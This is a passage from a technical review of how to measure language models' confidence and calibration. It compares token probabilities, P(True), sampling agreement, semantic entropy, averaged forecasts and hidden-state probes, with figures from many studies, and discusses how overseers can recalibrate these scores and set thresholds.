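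A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4's letter probabilities before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a set of exam questions. The pre-trained model was highly calibrated, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse. Anthropic had seen the same effect in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer. Computing the probabilities at a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it on three tests. With two options, that temperature turns a split of 99% and 1% into 86% and 14%.

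One explanation is that pre-training minimizes the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper. If a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, lowering that confidence would improve its training score. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pre-training should therefore remove such errors wherever the correction is easy to learn. Training on rewards doesn't provide this incentive and can encourage miscalibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites evidence that the reward models used in RLHF favour high-confidence replies whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it.

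Calibration depends on the type of post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, measuring confidence by sampling. The pre-trained version and one trained further on example replies were fairly well calibrated. The third, which had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, was significantly miscalibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same pattern for several reinforcement learning methods, and reports that another round of training on examples restored the calibration of a Qwen3 model. Such repairs may have a limit, since *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models fine-tuned further for performance enter a "non-calibratable regime".

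Token probabilities can remain informative after post-training. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* tested 15 chat models on multiple-choice questions. All were miscalibrated, but the models that did well on the questions assigned lower probabilities to wrong answers than to right ones. More accurate models also had more informative probabilities, though they were no better calibrated. In Murphy's terms, these models have high REL but useful resolution, so an overseer can recalibrate their probabilities using questions with known outcomes.

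P(True) can be a better starting point than likelihood. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* reports that on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the small model Phi-2 had a Brier score of 0.269 with length-averaged likelihoods and 0.204 to 0.210 with P(True), depending on the prompt. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, P(True) improved the score from 0.427 to between 0.360 and 0.370, which is still worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving every answer 50%.

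### The same answer in different contexts

The probability of an answer depends on the text before it, and whoever measures the probability chooses that text. Kim and Kang, in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested how much this choice matters in five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B with thinking turned off, and Ministral-3-8B. The questions came from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU. Each of the 20 combinations of model and data set had 734 to 1,155 answers.

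Each model gave its best guess and a stated probability in one reply. The researchers then held the answer, the stated probability and the correctness label fixed and changed only the text before the answer. They computed the length-normalized likelihood of the same string each time:

| Text before the answer | Mean token score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:" in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 |
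| The question in the user's message, "Answer:" at the start of the reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess, then "Answer:" at the start of the reply | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The prompt that produced the answer, then "Guess:" at the start of the reply | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The AUROC of the stated probabilities was 0.702 throughout. Stated confidence therefore looks much better than token confidence at ranking answers with the bare question (first row), but worse with the original prompt (last row). Token AUROC was higher with the original prompt than with the bare question in all 20 combinations, so the original prompt changed the order of the answers as well as the level of the scores.

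Changing the prompt affected calibration just as much, but in no consistent direction. With the bare question, the ECE gap between stated and token confidence averaged 0.304. Switching to the original prompt moved the gap by 0.287 on average, and the 95% interval for the shift excluded zero in 19 of the 20 combinations. In eight of them, the switch changed which method was better calibrated, by margins too large to attribute to chance.

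Yet the average ECE of the token scores was almost the same in both contexts (0.309 and 0.308), because two opposite errors happened to be about equally large on average. The scores were too low in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question, and too high in all 20 with the original prompt. The original prompt usually gave better-calibrated scores than the bare question when the model got more than half the questions right, but never when it got fewer than half right.

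Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess. Adding the request for a probability hardly affected the ranking. A likely reason is that different wordings of an answer compete for probability. After a bare question, a chat model may be about to write a full sentence, which makes a short answer improbable even if it's right. The multiple-choice results mostly fit this explanation. When the models answered with a letter, the shift in AUROC averaged 0.043, and which method was better never changed. The shift in ECE was small for four of the models but large for Qwen3.5-9B.

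Kim and Kang found that the shift was at least as large in four models of 14 to 72 billion parameters as in smaller ones. It was about half as large in the models' base versions, where token AUROC rose in only nine of 20 combinations.

An overseer should therefore read token probabilities under the same prompt that produces the answers, and set any threshold under that prompt too. A threshold of 0.7 that works in the last row of the table would reject nearly everything in the first. The score also favours answers that the model wrote under the prompt used for scoring. Kim and Kang took two answers from the same model to each question, one generated under the original prompt and one under the short-guess instruction. When both were scored under the original prompt, the first scored 0.187 higher. When both were scored with the bare question, they scored almost the same. So a threshold set on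 a model's own answers won't suit answers from another source.

A model's stated confidence in an answer it didn't write is a poor substitute for checking that answer. Kim and Kang inserted answers into the reply and let the models write only the probability. The models gave correct answers only 0.056 more confidence than plausible wrong answers from another model, and in 22% of pairs they gave the correct answer less. On TriviaQA, replacing one accepted spelling of a correct answer with another raised confidence by 0.114, so wording affected confidence more than correctness did. On questions that a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer.

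### A reporting checklist

How the tester grades the answers can matter almost as much as the context. With the bare question, the ECE gap moved by 0.181 when the tester required an exact match with the answer key instead of accepting an answer that contains it. With the original prompt, the same change moved the gap by only 0.005, because both methods were already overconfident. Using the first token's probability instead of the whole answer's moved the gap by 0.05 to 0.06, and changing the ECE formula moved it by at most 0.027.

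Kim and Kang turn their results into a checklist for anyone who compares stated and token confidence. Like the earlier list for stated probabilities, it asks for the prompt, the sampling settings, the grading rule and the answer format. A report should also include:

- confirmation that the token score and the correctness label both refer to the model's own answer, since scoring the answer key's wording instead lowered the token score by 0.458 in the original prompt
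- the full text before the answer when reading its probability, including the chat template (the hidden markers that separate messages), and the place where the answer starts
- the formula for combining token probabilities
- a ranking measure, such as AUROC, alongside ECE
- the ECE formula and its bins
- confidence intervals that compare both methods on the same answers, naming a winner only where the intervals exclude zero
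- the source and exact wording of any answer that someone else supplied for the model to rate

### After a chain of thought

Kim and Kang tested only answers that models gave without reasoning first. The probabilities of a reasoning model's answer tokens have another problem, because the chain of thought has usually settled the answer before the model writes it. If the chain ends with "so the total is 42", the model will give the token "42" a probability near 1 whether or not the calculation was right.

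Suppose a model's chains lead to 42 in 60% of runs and to 36 in the other 40%. Someone who runs the model once and gets 42 might read a token probability of 0.99, and someone who gets 36 might read 0.99 too. The uncertainty is in which chain the model happens to write, and the final tokens don't reveal it. Over many chains c,

P(answer | question) = Σ P(c | question) × P(answer | question, c),

and the interface returns only the last factor, for a single chain.

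Scores like these have no resolution. In the invented record, 700 of the 1,000 answers are correct. If a reasoning model gave every answer a token probability of 1.00, REL would be 0.09, RES would be zero and the Brier score would be 0.30, which is worse than method A's 0.250. ECE would also be 0.30, the share of wrong answers.

Real models come close to this. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, compared token-based scores on mathematics. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, give detailed results for what appears to be the same study. They tested five open models on grade-school word problems (GSM8K), versions of those problems with harder numbers (GSMHard) and simpler word problems (SVAMP). These are the results for two of the models, with ECE in the last four columns:

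| Model and data | Accuracy | Answer tokens, mean | All tokens, mean | P(True) | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 0.775 | 0.218 | 0.124 | 0.055 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSMHard | 0.258 | 0.725 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.078 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SVAMP | 0.820 | 0.175 | 0.068 | 0.104 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSMHard | 0.810 | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.183 | 0.028 |
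| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, SVAMP | 0.972 | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.026 |

For Qwen3-8B-Thinking, the ECE of the answer tokens equals the error rate on all three data sets, so nearly every answer must have had a probability close to 1. Llama-3.2-3B isn't a reasoning model, but it also writes out its working before the answer, and its answer-token probabilities are almost as close to 1.

In all 15 combinations of model and data, averaging over all the tokens, including the reasoning, gave a lower ECE than using only the answer tokens. The geometric mean over all tokens did so in 13. Ma and colleagues found that the running average tends to rise in replies that end with a right answer and fall in those that end with a wrong one. They conclude that many small differences during the reasoning add up to a useful signal.

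The low ECEs are weaker evidence of good calibration than they seem. When a method is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. Assuming this holds for the all-token average, its average confidence for Llama-3.2-3B was about 0.90 on GSM8K, 0.89 on GSMHard and 0.89 on SVAMP, while the model's accuracy was 78%, 26% and 82%. The confidence was barely lower on GSMHard, even though the model got about three quarters of those problems wrong. The method looks well calibrated on SVAMP mainly because the model's accuracy there happens to be close to 0.89. The other four models show much the same pattern.

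P(True) was clearly better than the answer tokens' probabilities for the two Llama models, but for the DeepSeek and Qwen models it was nearly as saturated as they were. On GSMHard, for example, Qwen3-8B-Thinking had an ECE of 0.183, nearly equal to its error rate of 0.190. Where P(True) works, Ma and colleagues found that adding the true-or-false question to the end of the original reply, instead of starting a new request, gave a similar ECE and cut the tokens to process by 88%.

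The last column uses Monte Carlo dropout. The software keeps the reply fixed, randomly switches off parts of the network, and recomputes the distribution for each answer token several times. It then measures disagreement as

entropy of the average distribution − average entropy of the distributions,

where entropy is a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If one run is certain of 42 and another is certain of 36, each has zero entropy, but their average is split evenly, so the disagreement is high. If both runs are split evenly in the same way, the disagreement is zero. Ma and colleagues convert this into a confidence between 0 and 1.

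Dropout had the lowest ECE on GSMHard for all five models. However, it takes about five passes through the model, requires control of the network, and needs a dropout rate chosen separately for each model and data set. It also can't show what would have happened if the model had reasoned differently, because every pass uses the same chain of reasoning.

### Confidence or just length?

Certainty is lower for tokens in the chain than for those in the answer. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports scores 3 to 20% higher in the answer than in the reasoning. Several methods therefore look for low certainty within the chain. DeepConf, for instance, computes a confidence for each token from the probabilities of the most likely candidates, averages it over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens, and uses the lowest average as the chain's score.

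Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested this score on 16 chains for each of 500 mathematics problems, using a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Within each problem, the score ranked right chains above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.585 on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and 0.625 on GSM8K. Ranking shorter chains higher gave 0.715 and 0.636. With the part of the score that length explains removed, its AUROC fell to 0.486 and 0.520, no better than chance.

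Longer chains get lower scores partly because they have more windows, and therefore more chances for the average to drift down. Mallappa showed this by following individual chains as they grew. Between 2,048 and 6,144 tokens, their lowest window average on MATH500 fell by 0.74. Shuffling the tokens of the same chains removed the slow drifts and reduced the fall to 0.15. Larger models may behave differently, but the comparison with length is easy to repeat on any model.

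Li and colleagues found something similar with a method that selects the reasoning tokens most relevant to the answer and multiplies their probabilities. Calibration generally improved when they replaced those probabilities with a constant, so that only the number of selected tokens mattered. Their own method counts the tokens at which two models' predictions differ strongly, and accuracy fell almost steadily as this count rose. This method can also work when the provider hides token probabilities, because the predictions can come from two open models run on the finished reasoning. It requires the full reasoning text, and an overseer should still check that the count predicts errors better than the length of the reasoning does.

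## Sampling repeatedly and measuring agreement

An overseer can estimate P(answer | question), which can't be estimated from a single chain of thought, by asking the same question k times and counting the answers. The share of runs that give the most common answer is the sampling consistency, or agreement, which researchers usually call self-consistency.

### From samples to a score

Each run should use the same prompt and settings in a fresh conversation. A program then extracts the final answers, puts those with the same meaning into one group, and counts. Suppose ten runs are asked when a factory opened, and six say 1998, three say 1989 and one says 2001. The agreement is 6/10 = 0.6. Another option is the entropy over the groups, which also takes the smaller groups into account. If sⱼ is group j's share of the samples,

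H = −Σ sⱼ ln sⱼ
= −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1)
= 0.90 nats.

Entropy, measured here in nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural), is 0 when all ten answers agree and 2.30 when all ten differ, so high values mean low confidence.

Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, compared agreement with two other scores. One is 1 − H/ln m, where m is the number of distinct answers. The other is the gap between the shares of the most common answer and the runner-up. Answers with the same agreement can have very different scores:

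| Sizes of the groups | Agreement | Entropy H | 1 − H/ln m | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.23 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

By plain entropy, the 6–4 split is the most certain of the three. By the other two scores it is the least certain, because the runner-up is so close. (When all answers agree, the normalized formula gives 0/0, and the program has to set the score to 1.)

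No score was best for every model. With 40 samples per question on nine reasoning data sets, GPT-4's Brier score was 0.114 with the gap, 0.116 with normalized entropy and 0.119 with agreement. For LLaMA-70B, agreement was best at 0.154 and normalized entropy worst at 0.182. Agreement is a sensible default because it is the simplest score and directly estimates a probability, though only the probability that the model gives a given answer.

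That probability depends on the temperature. If a model gives two one-word answers with probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, the split becomes 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, and at temperature 0 every run gives the same answer. Agreement rises without any change in the model's knowledge. Lyu and colleagues sampled at 0.4 and other researchers at up to 1, so their agreement scores aren't directly comparable.

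### Semantic entropy

Grouping answers is easy when they are numbers or option letters. For free text, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. They used GPT-3.5 to judge whether answers implied each other, comparing each new answer with one member of each existing group. Semantic entropy is the entropy over these groups. The standard version weights the answers by their token probabilities. A discrete version, which just counts the answers, performed similarly.

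With ten samples per question, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. An entropy that treated every wording as a different answer reached 0.691. The models tested, such as LLaMA 2 and Falcon, are now old, but grouping answers by meaning works for any model that answers in free text.

The grouping can wrongly separate answers that differ only in precision. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as unreliable. An overseer can avoid this by giving the grouping model the answer key's standard for how precise an answer needs to be.

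Long answers need an extra step because two biographies of the same person will mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims and, for each claim, had a model write questions that the claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim. This gives each claim a score, so a reviewer can see which ones to check.

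### How many samples are enough

Agreement among a few samples is a rough estimate of how often the model gives its main answer. If eight of ten answers match, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/10), or about 0.13, and halving it takes 40 samples in total. Ten matching answers are also weak evidence that the model always gives that answer. A model that gives its main answer 95% of the time will produce ten matching answers in about 60% of trials (0.95¹⁰), and one that gives it 74% of the time will still do so in about 5%.

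This noise makes the Brier score worse. For an answer that the model gives 80% of the time, using the share from ten samples as the probability adds 0.8 × 0.2/10 = 0.016 to the expected score. That is about three times method B's calibration error in the invented record of 1,000 answers.

Small samples also make models look more certain than they are. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common answer in ten samples has an average share of 0.62. Entropy has the same problem because rare answers often don't appear. If the true shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, ten samples miss the rarest answer 35% of the time, and the measured entropy averages 0.78 instead of 0.90. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports this bias in semantic entropy and offers an estimator that reduces it, but *SENECA* (2026) notes that no estimator of entropy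 is unbiased in every case.

Lyu and colleagues found that three to five samples gave much more reliable confidence estimates than one, and that Brier scores usually stopped improving after 15 to 20. A few samples give only a rough measurement of how far the answers spread, but the spread varies so much between questions that this is enough to distinguish many of them.

### Errors that the model repeats

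Even with unlimited samples, agreement measures only the spread of the model's own answers, so it detects errors that vary from run to run. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model that names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes as KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes as KRAS G12D. But a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in every run, and the wrong answer then gets the highest confidence score. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't help with such errors.

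*From Sampling to Cognition* (Li, He and colleagues, AAAI 2026) samples ten answers per trivia question from Llama-3-8B and distinguishes two cases in which all ten are wrong. The model is "stably wrong" if it gives the same wrong answer each time and "dispersed wrong" if it gives many different ones. Agreement is 1.0 if all ten answers are the same and 0.1 if all ten differ. The paper's "sampling accuracy", the share of samples that match the answer key, is 0 in both cases. An overseer can use sampling accuracy to build a training target, as the paper does, but not to judge a new answer whose correctness is unknown.

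Method B in the invented record has the same weakness as an agreement score. It gives 500 answers a probability of 1.00, and 50 of them are wrong. If that probability came from samples that all agreed, drawing more samples wouldn't reveal the errors. If a review costs $5 and each released error costs $100, an overseer who trusted the agreement and released all 500 answers would lose an average of $10 per answer, twice the cost of reviewing them.

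Making models larger doesn't seem to solve the problem. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 samples. As Qwen and Llama models grew from 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated errors. Poor scores are almost guaranteed here, because semantic entropy gives unanimous answers the highest possible confidence. P(True) and hidden-state probes also did worse on the repeated errors, which is more informative.

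In stronger models, most of the remaining errors may be ones the model repeats in every sample. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that when frontier models missed a question on the law school admission test, they typically gave the same wrong answer in all five samples. GPT-5 got 75 of 77 questions right and gave unanimous answers on 75. If both of its errors were among those 75 unanimous answers, reviewing every question with a split vote would have caught neither.

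Reasoning reduces a model's errors but makes the remaining ones harder to detect by measuring agreement. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on five benchmarks with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 8B model on competition mathematics (MATH-500), the chance rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also reduced the average share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14%.

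The clearest evidence of the danger comes from GPT-4.1, an older model without a reasoning mode. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from the GPT-4.1 family, 50 per question in each run. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 had an agreement of at least 0.8 in 77% of cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. Its agreement had a Brier score of 0.42, whereas a constant forecast of 48%, the majority answer's overall accuracy, would have scored 0.25. Raw agreement scored worse than such a constant forecast in all six GPQA conditions that Ding tested. It did correlate with correctness in every condition, though weakly, so it had some resolution for recalibration to use.

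The 48% is a rough figure. Students collected the answers with their own prompts and didn't log the model versions, and Ding notes that a minority of questions seem ambiguous or mislabelled. A rerun on 48 questions, with the model version logged, gave the same mean agreement, 0.89, and the same accuracy, 48%. In a small check of Claude Opus 4.7, 36% of the answers with high agreement were wrong.

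Some agreement between samples on multiple-choice questions comes from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of questions. An overseer should shuffle the options in every run and count answers by content instead of by letter.

Agreement can be high even when voting makes the answer worse. If each sample has a 30% chance of being right and a 50% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, a vote over many samples will almost always be wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting reduced accuracy on 57% and 66% of GPQA Diamond problems for two small models.

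A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. But Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both got wrong, when chance would produce about five. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, and four-option questions have only three wrong answers. Still, models can share mistakes, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

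### Mixing agreement with stated confidence

A model can state a probability in each run, which gives the overseer a second signal at almost no extra cost. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested this on 17 tasks with three reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. They averaged the stated probabilities of the runs that gave the majority answer, then averaged the result with the agreement:

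mix = ½ × agreement + ½ × average stated probability.

If two runs both answer 42, with stated probabilities of 90% and 80%, agreement is 1, the average stated probability is 0.85, and the mix is 0.925. If one run answers 42 at 90% and the other answers 36 at 80%, the program picks one at random. If it picks 42, agreement is 0.5, the stated probability is 0.90, and the mix is 0.70.

To measure the effect of sample size, Del and colleagues generated ten answers per question and repeatedly drew subsets of them. These are the average AUROCs:

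| Tasks | Runs | Stated | Agreement | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (3 tasks) | 2 | 0.734 | 0.706 | 0.842 |
| | 8 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.884 |
| Science and technology (8) | 2 | 0.758 | 0.666 | 0.802 |
| | 8 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.820 |
| Humanities and other (6) | 2 | 0.704 | 0.633 | 0.749 |
| | 8 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.770 |

In all three areas, combining agreement with stated probabilities over two runs beat using either signal alone over eight. In mathematics, a single stated probability scored 0.713, and adding a second run and combining the signals raised the score to 0.842. The combination helps partly because agreement between two runs can only be 0.5 or 1, which leaves most answers tied, and the stated probabilities break the ties. The exact weights hardly mattered as long as both signals counted.

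The mix's advantage over eight runs is smaller on individual mathematics tasks. On the two large ones, the mix with two runs scored 0.855 and 0.777, barely above stated confidence with eight runs (0.849 and 0.775). On AIME, which has just 60 questions, it scored 0.895, slightly below agreement with eight runs (0.900). On all three tasks, the mix used a quarter as many runs. It wins on average because the better single signal varies from task to task, and an overseer often won't know in advance which signal will be better.

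Del and colleagues tested only mid-sized models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters. If a stronger model gives the same answer in every sample on nearly every question, agreement adds almost nothing and the mix ranks answers mainly by stated confidence. The study also measured how well the mix ranks answers, not its calibration, because neither signal is reliable as a probability. A mix of 0.925 doesn't mean that 92.5% of such answers are right, so the overseer still has to recalibrate it before applying a threshold.

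### Averaging repeated forecasts

A good model asked to predict an event may give the more likely answer every time, so the overseer should ask for a probability in each run and average the numbers instead of counting answers. Five replies of 70% then average to 70%, and their agreement shows only that the forecast is stable.

Averaging improves the Brier score by a predictable amount. For forecasts p₁ to pₖ of one event with outcome y and average p̄,

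average of (pᵢ − y)² = (p̄ − y)² + variance of the pᵢ.

The squared error of the averaged forecast is lower than the average squared error of the single forecasts by exactly the variance between runs. Suppose three runs give a bill a 60%, 70% and 80% chance of passing, and it passes. Their squared errors average 0.097, while the average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.090.

If the runs are independent with variance σ², averaging k of them improves the expected score by σ²(1 − 1/k). Two runs give half the possible improvement, five give 80% and ten give 90%. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system that searches the web, shows the same pattern. Its scores improved sharply up to five forecasts and modestly from there to 15. On one set of questions, the Brier score was 0.1182 for a single forecast and 0.1140 for the mean of ten. The median did about as well, at 0.1138.

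The gain can be larger when the forecasts vary more. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) averaged ten GPT-5.1 forecasts per question and cut the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1417. Averaging also produced 53% fewer contradictions such as giving a candidate a higher chance of winning by at least five points than by at least one. A model trained to reconcile related forecasts by reading their reasoning lowered the Brier score further, to 0.1375.

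Some forecasters average log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of probabilities, which gives extreme forecasts more weight. For forecasts of 50% and 99%, the ordinary mean is 74.5% and the log-odds mean is 91%. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Kevin Murphy, 2026) found a small benefit from log-odds averaging with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ordinary mean is safer when a single run might be far off, because one forecast of 99.99% can dominate the log-odds mean.

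Having a model combine the forecasts gives mixed results. In *AIA Forecaster*, a supervisor that searched for evidence to settle disagreements scored 0.1125, but one that only tried to pick the best of ten forecasts scored 0.1191, worse than the simple mean. Murphy tried a version of the searching supervisor, and it also did worse than the mean. No method of averaging can remove an error that all the runs share. If every run gives 90% when the evidence supports 60%, the average is still 90%.

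### What the samples cost

Each extra run of a reasoning model means generating another full chain of thought. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens per run, which is why they recommend two runs and the mix. Running the samples in parallel saves time but not money. Free-text answers also need to be compared and grouped. With two checks per comparison, one in each direction, ten answers take 18 checks if they all agree and up to 90 if they all differ.

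Stopping early saves many of these runs. In Ding's simulation, a rule that stopped sampling once a consensus emerged needed 19.8 samples on average instead of 50, with the same error rate for the majority answer. An overseer who releases only unanimous answers can stop at the first disagreement and send the question to a reviewer.

Whether repeated sampling is worthwhile depends on how often unanimous answers are wrong. Suppose each run costs 5 cents, so nine extra runs cost $0.45, while a review still costs $5 and an error $100. If 2% of unanimous answers are wrong, releasing one without review saves $5 − $2 = $3 on average, so the extra runs cover their cost if at least 15% of answers are unanimous. If more than 5% of unanimous answers are wrong, the overseer would review them anyway, so the extra runs save nothing.

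## Comparing the methods on the same questions

The best method differed between two large comparisons. Tao and colleagues ran 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and found that hedging words gave better calibration and better ranking than token probabilities or stated numbers. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 23 versions of open models on other multiple-choice exam questions. They found that token probabilities were best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten samples, then hedging words, then stated numbers.

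### Why published rankings conflict

The main reason is probably that the two teams read different tokens. Terranova and colleagues used the normalized probability of the option letter. Tao and colleagues took the geometric mean over the whole response, which included a short chain of thought, so most of their tokens had little to do with which option was right. The prompt matters too. In Terranova and colleagues' tests, the option-letter probability had an average ECE of 0.11 under a plain prompt and 0.28 when the prompt also asked for a hedged answer. Kim and Kang also changed which method looked better by changing only the text before the answer.

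The type of question can also change how the methods rank. Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options and had chat models of 8 to 12 billion parameters answer in their own words. Hedging words then had a lower ECE than token probabilities (0.490 against 0.537), though both errors are far too high for either method to be used without recalibration.

Some of the conflicts between studies come from the models they tested. OpenAI reported that post-training made GPT-4's letter probabilities less calibrated, while Tao and colleagues found that it improved all three of their methods in the Qwen3 family. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, worsened the calibration of token probabilities and sampling but improved that of stated numbers and hedging words. Very small models can also make a method look better than it is. In the study of 80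 models, very small models often ignored the requested format or left out hedging words. The model that judged the hedging tended to rate these replies as uncertain. Many of them were also wrong, so the hedging method seemed good at spotting errors.

The choice of metric can reverse the order even when everything else is the same. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* scores three signals on the same 842 questions, using Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters:

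| Signal | ECE | REL | RES | Brier | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worded confidence (five phrases with fixed probabilities) | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 | 0.15 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.034 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 | 0.25 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 | 0.28 |

Worded confidence has the best ECE but the worst Brier score, while agreement has the worst ECE but the best Brier score. Agreement gets the better Brier score because it has twice the resolution of worded confidence, which far outweighs its larger calibration error. The two smallest REL values may be pure noise, because even perfectly calibrated probabilities would show a REL of about 0.001 to 0.002 with 842 answers in up to ten bins.

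Worded confidence probably has lower resolution than reported, because the researchers recalibrated it separately for each combination of model and test, which added information about how hard each test was. Its correlation with the probe rose from 0.09 before recalibration to 0.83 afterwards, mostly because both then reflected the difficulty of the tests.

The same split between calibration and ranking appears across models. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two as having almost no rank correlation across Tao's 80 models. If the aim is to find the wrong answers, choosing a model by its ECE is therefore close to choosing at random.

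### Hedging words in seven languages

Hedging words have to be converted into numbers, and people disagree about how to convert them. Terranova and colleagues collected 80 hedged answers in each of seven languages: English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. For each answer, seven to ten annotators gave the lowest and highest confidence the wording could express. The researchers then fitted a probability distribution to these ranges, so that a word such as "probably" stands for a spread of values instead of one number.

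The ranges averaged 23 percentage points wide in English and 29 in Hindi. Italian and Hindi speakers read the weakest phrases as more confident than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers read the strongest phrases as less confident. With ranges this wide, hedging words can only rank answers roughly.

English also had the best calibration on average across methods and models. Its lead was statistically significant over every language except French, and calibration still differed by language after the researchers controlled for accuracy. An overseer whose users write in several languages should therefore check calibration in each one.

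The models were often overconfident when they stated probabilities as numbers, but they sometimes gave their chosen option less than 25%. These low numbers were inconsistent with the choice, because the most probable of four options must have a probability of at least 25%.

### Hidden-state probes

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe turns one such list into a probability. The usual formula is

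p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each of its numbers, and b is a constant. The term w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. If w·h + b is 0, the probability is 0.50, and if it is 1.5, the probability is 0.82. Training chooses w and b so that the probabilities fit answers whose correctness is already known.

Xi and colleagues trained a probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions. It reads the hidden state at the last token before the answer, when the model has finished its chain of thought. They then tested it on 1,000 new questions from each of four factual tests, with ten answers per question. For the same answers, they also recorded the probability that the model stated. These are Murphy's terms for Qwen3-14B on two of the tests, with UNC and skill worked out from the model's accuracy:

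| Test | Accuracy | Signal | REL | RES | UNC | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | Stated probability | 0.052 | 0.059 | 0.198 | 0.04 |
| TriviaQA | 73% | Probe | 0.001 | 0.116 | 0.198 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | Stated probability | 0.480 | 0.001 | 0.062 | −7.8 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | Probe | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.062 | −0.24 |

(The skill of the stated probabilities is approximate, because 2% of the TriviaQA answers and 15% of the SimpleQA answers came without a usable number.)

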